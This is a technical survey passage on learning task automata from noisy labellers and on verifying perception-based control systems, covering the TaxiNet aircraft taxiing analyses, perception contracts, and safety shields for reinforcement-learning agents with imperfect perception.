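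The remaining 35% reflects the same base-rate effect that produces false alarms in intrusion detection.

To learn the automaton, Prob-IRM converts each uncertain trace into ten definite ones by randomly setting each predicate to true or false according to its estimated probability. It marks each trace as a success, a failure or incomplete. A logic-learning program, ILASP, then searches for the automaton with the lowest total penalty for complexity and misclassified traces. ILASP can therefore leave a few odd traces unexplained instead of adding states to account for sensor errors. Meanwhile, the agent trains with the current automaton. If the automaton's predictions of how runs end become too inaccurate, Prob-IRM learns a new one.

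The 2026 experiments tested three noise levels, at which a detection was correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Because the events are rare, even the noisiest sensor makes few mistakes. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a detection is correct 80% of the time if the sensor is wrong at about one step in 200. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where two sensors were.

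Under these conditions, Prob-IRM generally matched agents with a handwritten automaton, though it took longer to train. The exception was the task with four places at 80% reliability, where one of the five sets of maps lowered its results. A recurrent network without an automaton failed all three office tasks at every noise level. An earlier automaton learner that treats its labels as correct solved them without noise but performed worse with it. Prob-IRM also solved three tasks in which the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a set order.

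At 80% reliability, agents did well with up to three places to visit, worse with four and much worse with five, because the chance of recording a successful run without any label errors shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer. Noise was also harder to handle when it affected all the sensors. In the 2024 version, training on the coffee task became slow and unreliable once detections were less than about 75% reliable, and at 50% it did not finish within 24 hours.

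In the 2026 version of that test, the learned automaton outperformed the handwritten one. Both agents used independent updating. With the handwritten automaton, the probability of "task complete" rose slightly at every step until the program ended some runs too early. With the learned automaton, this probability rose more slowly. The learned automaton was therefore better suited to the sensors, but not necessarily a more accurate statement of the task.

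Parac and colleagues acknowledge that independent updating has the flaw Li and colleagues identified. In their example, an agent that stays beside the coffee machine raises its estimate of the probability that it has coffee from 65% to 88% and then 96%, without learning anything new. They report that this had little effect in practice, but most of their experiments used simulated sensors with fixed error rates, which are a weak test of mistakes that recur in particular places. When they instead used simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random runs, agents performed below the optimum with both learned and handwritten automata. These classifiers were also less accurate overall, so the result does not isolate the effect of repeated errors. The predicate for decorations, the only thing the agent must avoid, had the lowest average F1 score, 0.59.

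The automaton can also leave out a step that the task requires. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, every successful trace contains both events, and the simplest automaton that fits these traces requires only reaching the office. It would then accept a run without coffee in a building with a second entrance. Like a reasoning shortcut, this automaton fits all the training data but has the wrong meaning.

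### A vision-language model as the labeller

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that accepts text and images, to label simulated scenes without special training. They describe an earlier system, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), as learning its labelling function from manually labelled runs and then treating the labels as correct. RM-VLM instead estimates how often the model misses or falsely reports each predicate, and includes both rates in the belief update. It also uses physical knowledge. For example, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of "drawer open" has no effect while the drawer is locked.

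The table shows how often a robot arm completed four tasks with each method of tracking the automaton's state.

| Task | Trusting each label | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

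Independent updating did no better than trusting each label on any of the four tasks, so replacing a yes-or-no answer with a probability does not necessarily improve performance. RM-VLM's belief recovered nearly all the lost performance except when the robot had to close and lock both the drawer and the window. Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute this exception to the difficulty of recognising a closed drawer or window. Gemma's label for "window fully open" was right in 59% of images, while always answering "no" would have been right in 64%.

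RM-VLM's update still treats labelling errors at different steps as independent given the true predicates. For the robot arm, Gemma labelled only every tenth image, and the researchers filled in labels for the images in between. One mistake can therefore affect several neighbouring images, and the update counts each of them as separate evidence.

### What training requires

None of these methods needs true labels once the agent is in operation, but all of them need some reliable information beforehand.

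| Method | True labels before or during training | True rewards or outcomes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting each label, or independent updating, as Li and colleagues tested them | Yes, to train the labeller, except in the mining task | Yes, rewards |
| Predicting the state from the history | Yes, including the true automaton states | Yes, rewards |
| Prob-IRM | No, but it needs each sensor's error rates and how often each event occurs | Yes, whether each run ended in success or failure |
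| RM-VLM | A small set of labelled runs to estimate error rates | No, it calculates rewards from the belief |

A pretrained labeller can reduce the need for labels. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without any training on Traffic Light, was nearly as useful there as a network trained on true labels. But it could replace the labeller only for the two methods that work from individual predicates, and those methods mishandle repeated errors. Predicting the automaton's state from the history can correct for such errors, but Li and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly when some transitions are rare in the training data. In a safety rule, the transition into the violated state is often one of the rarest.

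## Proving a camera-guided aircraft safe

If engineers know how often a labeller makes each kind of mistake, they can calculate how often those mistakes will lead to a violation. Researchers have done this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. In one calculation, the probability that the aircraft fails within 40 steps is at most 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. A computer derives these figures exactly from a model, but the model's error rates come from test images. In another approach, called perception contracts, engineers prove that an aircraft lands safely as long as its perception errors stay within certain limits, then measure how often the errors stay within them.

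### The taxiing task

Boeing's network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A controller uses both estimates to steer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures of the taxiing system in a flight simulator, traced their causes and retrained the network. This eliminated several kinds of failure, but such a search cannot show how likely the remaining ones are.

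Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, set out to calculate that probability. Boeing gave them two requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from it, because it would be hard to manoeuvre from there. To keep the calculation finite, they divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into "left", "straight" and "right". This gives 15 states, plus error states for leaving the taxiway or turning too far. (Researchers also use TaxiNet to test shields.)

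The simplified controller can command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. A simple motion model then gives the next state. For example, if an aircraft in the centre turns right when it should go straight, it moves one strip to the right and points right. With perfect perception, the aircraft in this model never reaches an error state, so every failure in the calculation comes from the labeller.

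### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

A confusion matrix shows how often a network outputs each state for each true state. The table gives TaxiNet's matrix for the heading, measured on 11,108 test images.

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
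| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each report:

α(s, ŝ) = C(s, ŝ) / Σ C(s, s′),

where C(s, ŝ) is the number of images with true state s and reported state ŝ, and the sum runs over all reports s′. Păsăreanu and colleagues made a similar table for the position. TaxiNet did best near the centreline, which they attribute to its training. In the outermost strip on the left, it placed the aircraft correctly in only 25% of images and put it in the centre strip in 38%.

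The two tables then replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a reported position and heading at random from the rows for the true state. The controller chooses a command based on this report, and the motion model moves the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Its size depends on the number of states, not the size of the network.

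A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all paths to an error state. The query for leaving the taxiway is

P = ? [F (position = error)],

where F means "eventually", here within a chosen number of steps.

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre and points straight ahead. The controller should steer it straight, but because of TaxiNet's errors it does so only 61% of the time. It turns the aircraft right 27% of the time and left 12% of the time. The most likely way to leave the taxiway within three moves is a mistaken right turn (26.6%), followed by going straight instead of turning back (19.9%), and then the same mistake again (17.2%). Multiplying these gives about 0.9%, and adding all the other paths hardly changes the figure. The probability of turning too far within three moves is 1.7%.

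### Rejecting suspicious images

To reduce these probabilities, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard that rejects images on which TaxiNet is probably wrong. They used a program to search the network's internal activity for patterns that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern of eight conditions on individual neurons appeared for 755 of 5,554 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all 755. If an image produces one of the selected patterns, the system rejects it and takes another image. After ten rejections in a row, the system switches to a safe mode.

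The guard rejected 17.9% of the test images. On the rest, TaxiNet's heading was right 76% of the time, compared with 70% without the guard. In the model, the guard reduces the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves from 0.9% to 0.4%, and of turning too far from 1.7% to 0.8%. Nobody has proved that the patterns indicate errors on new images, so the improvement, like the original error rates, is measured rather than proved.

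The model also makes safe mode look extremely rare because it treats each new image as an independent draw. Under that assumption, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 30 million. But an aircraft facing steady glare would take ten very similar images, and the guard might well reject them all.

### What the failure probability depends on

The model checker's calculation is correct for the Markov chain, but it applies to the aircraft only if the motion model is accurate and the error rates hold in operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples from the same distribution as the images the aircraft's camera will capture. A new airport or a different season could violate this assumption.

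Each row of the table also needs enough images. The test set contained 398 images from the outermost strip on the left. TaxiNet never reported that the aircraft was on the right in these images, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. The mistake is dangerous because the controller could respond by turning left, off the taxiway. With no such mistakes in 398 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

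Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool to calculate confidence intervals for the overall failure probability. Within two hours, it could analyse at most three moves, and only after they had removed the transitions that never occurred in the data. The intervals therefore leave out mistakes that had not appeared in testing. In the one shorter run where they could include such mistakes, doing so made very little difference.

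The model also assumes that errors at different steps are independent once the true state is known. The mining robot's labels violated this assumption, and consecutive images of the same taxiway probably do too. If the three mistakes in the example shared a cause that lasted for the whole run, such as poor light, the probability of all three occurring could be as high as 17.2%, about 19 times the model's 0.9%.

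### Separate tables for bright and dark taxiways

Light strongly affected TaxiNet's accuracy. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network's heading output was correct in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the output was "left" more often (621 images) than "straight" (499).

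Watson and colleagues built a Markov chain for each lighting condition and joined the chains in 20-step stretches. The table shows the highest possible failure probability over 40 steps for an aircraft that is at least 90% likely to start in the centre and pointing straight. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

| Light in the two stretches | Failure probability |
|---|---|
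| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images in one table | 30.7% |

The single table is accurate for neither day nor night. It also samples the lighting independently at every step, so day can turn to night between two consecutive images. An operator who relied on the table would either ground a system that works fairly well by day or underestimate its failures at night by almost half.

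For longer runs, Watson and colleagues proved a general rule. Suppose that, from certain starting conditions, every stretch fails with a probability of at most ε, and that an aircraft that gets through a stretch meets the same conditions again. Then k stretches in a row fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In bright light the rule works with ε = 1%, so the limit for ten stretches is 9.6%. If bright and dark stretches can follow each other in any order, the researchers could show only ε = 30.6%, and the limit reaches 67% after three stretches. They advise readers to take the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the model is coarse. The difference between bright and dark is more credible, since both calculations use the same controller and motion model.

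Dividing the images by lighting removes one cause of repeated errors. Within each kind of light, errors are still modelled as depending only on the aircraft's state, so wet tarmac or a dirty lens would need its own images and table.

### Checking the model in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a statistical check that a model still fits the place where a system will operate. They first replace each error rate with a confidence interval. TaxiNet's 10.7% rate of reporting "left" for "right", for example, would become a range of roughly 9% to 12%. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success, denoted 1 − β, across all combinations of rates within these ranges.

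Next, they collect data with known true states in the new environment and use them to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the new error rates also lie within the ranges. The combined guarantee is that, with probability 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they lower the success rate that the model checker can guarantee.

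Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simple simulated tasks, neither involving an aircraft. In one, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In four environments like the original, the calculated probability that the original model fit was 65–78%. In ten environments with a biased sensor, that probability was zero, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers included only large changes because they could not tell whether the original model still applied after smaller ones.

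The 65–78% figures are also medians over all the states, so the fit may be worse in up to half of them. The theorem for new environments covers a stricter measure, which uses the worst state. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because states with little data score badly even when the model fits. This choice could be dangerous for an aircraft, because the states near the edge of the taxiway matter most and are rare in the data. Only 9% of the TaxiNet images came from the two outermost strips.

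### Perception contracts

A perception contract sets limits on errors instead of assigning them probabilities. For each true state x, it specifies a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a different team from the one behind the mining robot, require a contract to have two properties:

- Conformance: for every state x and environment e in a given range, the system's estimate lies in M(x).
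- Correctness: if every estimate lies in M(x), the aircraft never leaves its safe region.

Correctness and conformance together imply that the real system is safe in the environments where conformance holds. Correctness depends only on the contract, the controller and the equations of motion, so a program can prove it by calculating every state the aircraft could reach with the errors the contract allows. This calculation covers every sequence of allowed errors, including the same error at every step, so the proof does not require errors to be independent. Conformance depends on the camera, the network and the weather, and researchers can only measure it.

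Engineers can also derive the limits without examining a network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use a program that finds every sequence of true states and estimates that would lead to a violation. They prove that the system is safe if and only if the perception system never produces one of these sequences. In the taxiing model above, for example, an aircraft that starts in the centre and points straight turns too far if TaxiNet twice in a row reports it as centred and pointing left, because the controller turns right both times.

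A runtime monitor can watch for such sequences. It usually has only the estimates, so it must reject any sequence that would be dangerous for some possible true state, and it therefore interrupts some safe runs too.

### Landing in low sun

Li and colleagues tested contracts on a simulated aircraft approaching a runway, starting 2.3 kilometres away at a height of 120 metres. A network finds certain points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and angles. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The researchers varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

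To build the contract, they sampled 40,000 combinations of aircraft state and lighting. One regression predicted the typical estimate for each state, and another predicted a radius around it that would include the required share of estimates. If p̂ is the share measured on n samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For δ = 0.1% and a margin of one percentage point, this takes about 34,500 samples. A measured share of 91% then supports the claim that the true share is at least 90% for the same distribution of states and lighting.

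The proof failed over the full range of lighting because the errors were too large. The program then removed lighting conditions with large errors, divided the starting positions into smaller groups and tried again. After 12 rounds the proof succeeded, with a measured conformance of 92.4%.

Most of the removed conditions had very weak or very strong ambient light. The program also removed a region where the ambient light was nearly normal but the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway. Li and colleagues found that glare there made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. The same sun angle helped when the ambient light was weak. In ten simulated approaches under removed conditions, the aircraft left its boxes eight times.

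Under the accepted conditions, all 30 simulated approaches stayed inside the safe boxes. But the theorem applies only if every estimate lies within the contract, and 1.4% of the 30,000 estimates did not, an average of about 14 per approach. One aircraft also left the set of states that the proof had calculated as reachable, although it stayed inside the boxes. The evidence for safety is therefore mainly the 30 successful runs, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

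### A drone flying through gates

In the other study by Li and colleagues, a drone had to fly through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of their laboratory, with varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive to fog and light that they aimed for a conformance of only 70%. After 23 rounds, the program proved the flight safe in conditions close to clear and bright, where measured conformance was 72.4%. All 20 test flights in those conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 in other conditions failed.

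More than a quarter of the sampled estimates broke this contract, so the proof adds little to the evidence from the test flights, where 93.6% of the estimates met it. The drone also combines each image with earlier ones, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the path it has flown as well as its current state. Li and colleagues therefore took their samples along the planned route, and their measurements may not hold on another route.

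In both studies, the method was good at finding conditions to avoid. An airport could use the result about low sun to decide when pilots should land manually, even though the proof does not show how safe the remaining landings are.

### Correcting estimates during operation

A contract gives the possible estimates for each true state, but controlling a moving vehicle requires knowing the possible true states for a given estimate. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to provide this set for a real quadcopter landing on a marked pad. The quadcopter was allowed to switch off its motors only inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. In tests, the pad's true position lay outside the network's set less than 0.2% of the time. A controller that allowed for the whole set landed safely, while one that used only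 the estimate did not. A theorem bounds the error rate on new data from the same distribution, but the bound weakens as the network grows relative to its training data.

Miao and colleagues simulate a car that acts on the riskiest state in such a set, and prove that the corrected car stays safe under two main conditions. The first is that the set always includes the true state, but it did so in 91.2% of test cases. The second is that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

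The condition on commands is reasonable for braking, since braking that is hard enough for a 10-metre gap is also hard enough for a 20-metre gap. It is much harder to meet for steering. A car at the left edge of its lane is as close to danger as one at the right edge, but steering right moves the first car back towards the centre and takes the second out of its lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error to satisfy the condition, but did not prove that it holds.

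The results also varied with the steering method. For each of the three methods, 15 scenarios were unsafe without the correction, and the correction restored safety in 6, 12 and 15 of them, respectively. The steering method probably affects how often the set fails to contain the true state, because it determines which states the car reaches.

### Modelling the camera itself

A proof can cover the network as well if engineers have a formula for the images the camera will produce. A trained image generator, like the one Serrano and colleagues used for lane markings, can provide such a formula. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. The aim was to verify that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre. As with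 the lane markings, such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) replaces the learned generator with a geometric model of the camera. It expresses the relation between the aircraft's position and the image of the runway as extra layers in front of the network that controls the landing, so existing tools can verify the combined network. This removes the uncertainty about a learned generator, but it works only for simple images and has to be designed for each application.

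Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, allow several objects in a scene to move separately. For a range of states, their program calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, then carries these limits through the controller and the equations of motion. The resulting set of states is guaranteed to include every state the simulated system can reach, and this guarantee does not require a measured error rate.

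The method was demonstrated on three simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, with images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The pixel limits became looser with every step. For a pendulum with two arms, calculating them for a single step took 26 seconds at the largest image size. The method also needs a complete description of the scene, so a proof for a taxiway would not cover a vehicle or shadow missing from that description.

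## Shields for agents that misperceive their state

The failure probabilities calculated for the taxiing aircraft help engineers decide whether to use a system. A shield blocks dangerous actions during operation, but this requires an accurate estimate of the system's current state, which a camera and a neural network can get wrong. The original shields guarantee that no violation occurs if the labels are correct. Later shields allow for labelling errors, but they either give a weaker guarantee or block so many actions that the system often cannot continue. In simulations of the taxiing aircraft, one of the most careful designs failed in 25.5% of 20-step runs and ran out of permitted actions in another 21.5%.

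### Computing a shield as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning program opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each change.

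The computation starts with two automata. The safety automaton represents the specification. It reads the label and action at each step and enters an error state as soon as they break a rule. The other automaton, the world model, conservatively describes how the water level can change.

An algorithm combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment chooses a label that the world model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the safety automaton enters its error state. The winning region W contains every game state from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the states that are not errors and removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. In game state g with label l, the shield permits the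 actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the next game state.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, enough to raise the level from 94 litres to the limit of 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the world model.

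### One misread cell

The proof relies on a labelling function f, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an observer function. According to the theorem, the sequence of true labels and actions (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), … always satisfies the specification. This guarantee holds only if the shield receives the true label f(s) at every step, which a learned labeller cannot ensure.

Consider a robot on a 3 by 3 grid with a pit in the centre. It can move one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The shield blocks exactly the four fatal moves, one from each of the cells next to the pit.

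Suppose the robot is in the cell west of the pit, but the network outputs the north-west corner. Moving east from the corner is safe, so the shield allows this move and the robot falls into the pit. This happens even though the specification, the world model and the computation of the shield are all correct.

The shield could sometimes detect such an error from the robot's earlier movements. If the robot was in the south-west corner and moved north, it cannot now be in the north-west corner. But the original construction counts any label that the world model excludes as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The game then stays won, so a single impossible label from a learned labeller could make the shield permit every action for the rest of the run. It would be safer to treat such a label as an alarm.

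Current shielding software still depends on a correct observer function, which translates each observation into a state of the world model. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) adds shields to standard learning programs and requires the user to supply this function. This function is simple to write if the observation already contains the robot's coordinates, but for a camera image it would have to be a learned labeller.

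### Weighing actions by sensor probabilities

A neural network usually outputs a probability, such as an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead. An ordinary shield needs a definite label, so the system has to round this to "obstacle". Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probability directly. Their shield changes how often the agent chooses each action:

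π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s).

Here π is the agent's original policy, π⁺ is the shielded policy, and P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy in state s. The shield raises the probability of actions that are safer than this average and lowers the probability of less safe ones.

In their example, a car's sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, 20% on the left and 50% on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The table completes the example with the assumptions that steering into an obstacle always causes a crash and that the other two actions are safe.

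| Action | Original policy | Probability that it is safe | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Accelerate | 50% | 28% | 26.9% |
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Steer left | 10% | 80% | 15.4% |
| Steer right | 20% | 50% | 19.2% |

The shield raises the probability of a safe action from 52% to 68%, but accelerating is still the most likely choice. Yang and colleagues prove only that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original one when safety is calculated from the sensor probabilities and the safety rules. In this example, a shield that rounded those probabilities would forbid accelerating and raise the probability of a safe action to at least 76%.

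The formula's main advantage is that training can also use it to penalise the policy for being unsafe, because small changes in the policy produce small changes in safety. In three simulated games with sensors that were over 99% accurate, agents trained this way committed 24.5% fewer violations than agents with a rounding shield. With perfect sensors the reduction was 25.7%, so most of the benefit probably comes from the training rather than the treatment of sensor noise.

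### Keeping every possible state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that does not use probabilities. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states the agent could be in. After each action, it replaces the set with every state the action could have led to, then removes the states that could not have produced the new observation. It permits an action only if every set that could result still leaves the agent a way to stay safe.

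Suppose the robot on the grid starts in the north-west corner and tries to move south, but its wheels may slip. It is then either still in the corner or in the cell west of the pit. If the camera cannot distinguish these two cells, the shield treats both as possible and blocks "east", which could move the robot into the pit. It can still permit "south", which is safe from either cell.

Carr and colleagues prove that this shield reduces the probability of a violation to zero over any number of steps. They need to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) likewise states that the winning region does not depend on the probabilities. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the world model can include transitions that never occur, as long as it includes all those that do.

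This guarantee is very strong but hard to obtain with a neural network, because engineers have to know which misreadings are impossible. As with TaxiNet, they cannot learn this from a test set. If they allow for every misreading, the observations never rule out any states, and the shield soon has to block nearly every action.

The number of possible belief supports is also a problem. A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is 65,535 for 16 states and about 10¹⁵ for 50. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) combines smaller shields that limit the size of the belief supports to keep the computation manageable.

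### Prediction sets and conformal prediction

A shield can also ignore unlikely states, with a small, known risk of ignoring the true one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this by turning a network's output into a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) sets out the procedure. Engineers first choose a score s(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits image x, for example 1 minus the probability that the network gives to y. They calculate the score of the true label for n calibration images, which the network did not see in training. For an error rate α, the cut-off q is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores are in increasing order. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score is at most q:

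C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

With 99 calibration images and α = 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves the guarantee by considering where the new image's score ranks among the calibration scores. The 100 possible positions are equally likely, and in 95 of them the score does not exceed the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the sets are then larger. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set containing every label would meet the guarantee trivially, so useful sets should be no larger than necessary.

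The argument requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition.

The 95% is also an average over all images. Suppose 90% of a taxiing aircraft's images come from near the centreline, where the set always contains the true state, and the other 10% come from the edge, where it does so only half the time. The average is still 95%, even though mistakes are most dangerous at the edge. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee 95% for each image except by returning every label.

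### The conformal shield

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine prediction sets with an ordinary shield. They first compute the shield Δ for an agent with perfect perception. In state s, it permits an action if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps at or below a limit λ. The conformal shield then permits only the actions that Δ permits in every state of the prediction set:

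permitted(C) = ⋂ Δ(s), for all s in C.

If the prediction set for the robot on the grid contains the north-west corner and the cell west of the pit, the shield blocks "east". If the set contains all four cells next to the pit, each move is fatal from one of them, so the shield blocks every move and the robot is stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the design on a simulated version of the TaxiNet task. They collected images by placing a wheeled robot at random positions on a taxiway and used 15% of the images for calibration. In operation, however, the prediction sets determine which actions the shield permits, the actions determine where the robot goes, and its position determines the next image. The images in operation therefore come from a different distribution than the calibration images and are not exchangeable with them.

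Recalibrating on images from shielded runs changes the prediction sets, which changes the robot's path and therefore the images again. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeating the recalibration several times, but leave studying this to future work. They also leave open whether each permitted action is safe with probability at least 1 − α, although they describe the shield in their abstract as providing local safety. Bounding the probability of failure over a whole run is also future work, and the bound they prove applies only to agents with perfect perception.

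Even if 95% coverage held at every step, it would guarantee little over a long run. Over 20 steps, the union bound on the chance that at least one set omits the true state is 20 × 5% = 100%. Sets with 99.5% coverage reduce the bound to 10%, but they are larger and leave fewer permitted actions. In the experiments, higher coverage led to fewer failures and more stuck runs.

### Beliefs with uncertain error rates

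A belief gives each state a probability, while prediction sets and belief supports don't show which of the remaining states are more likely. But calculating a belief requires the labeller's error rates, which engineers can only estimate from a limited number of test images. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal replace each estimated rate with a confidence interval and track all the beliefs compatible with the intervals.

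The example has two states. The agent's last action did not change the state, and the belief currently gives state 1 a probability between 40% and 60%. The labeller has two possible outputs, A and B.

| True state | Probability of output A | Probability of output B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65–95% | 10–30% |
| 2 | 10–50% | 60–80% |

The two probabilities in each row must add up to 100%, which narrows the intervals. In state 1, output B occurs 10% to 30% of the time, so output A must occur 70% to 90% of the time. In state 2, output A occurs 20% to 40% of the time.

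The labeller now outputs A. If b is the earlier probability of state 1, and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of output A in the two states, the new probability of state 1 is

b′ = b w₁ / (b w₁ + (1 − b) w₂).

The lowest value results from b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4:

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 7/13 ≈ 54%.

The highest results from b = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2:

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 27/31 ≈ 87%.

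Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the shield requires each action to be safe with probability at least β = 60%. The interval-belief shield blocks it because the probability that the action is safe could be as low as 54%. A shield that uses the midpoint of each interval calculates 73% and permits the action. A support-based shield blocks it at any threshold because state 2 is still possible.

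With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. Scarbro and Mangal therefore calculate upper and lower limits on the probability of each state. This "envelope" contains every possible belief and some impossible ones, so it can make the shield too strict but never too permissive. They also test a faster version that tracks a sample of 500 beliefs. This version can miss the worst case, and they do not prove it safe.

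The proof for the envelope requires every interval to contain its true rate at the same time. With 16 states and 16 possible outputs, the table has 256 rates. Under the union bound, 95% confidence in the whole table requires about 99.98% confidence in each interval, which makes the intervals wider.

### How the guarantee decays

Suppose every permitted action is acceptable to the perfect-perception shield with probability at least β, and an acceptable action keeps the system in its safe region with probability at least γ. Each step is then safe with probability at least βγ. Scarbro and Mangal prove that the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

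(βγ)^H,

provided that the intervals contain the true error rates. In their experiments γ = 1, because the perfect-perception shield permits only actions with no unsafe outcome. With β = 0.95, the guarantee for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, and for 100 steps it is 0.6%. To guarantee 99% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9995.

The table compares this guarantee with the share of simulated runs that did not fail. In the Obstacle task, an agent must cross a grid without hitting obstacles.

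| Task | Steps | β | Guaranteed safety | Runs without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 20 | 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% |
| TaxiNet | 20 | 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% |
| TaxiNet | 20 | 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% |
| Obstacle | 25 | 0.85 | 1.7% | 88% |
| Obstacle | 25 | 0.90 | 7.2% | 88% |
| Obstacle | 25 | 0.95 | 27.7% | 94% |

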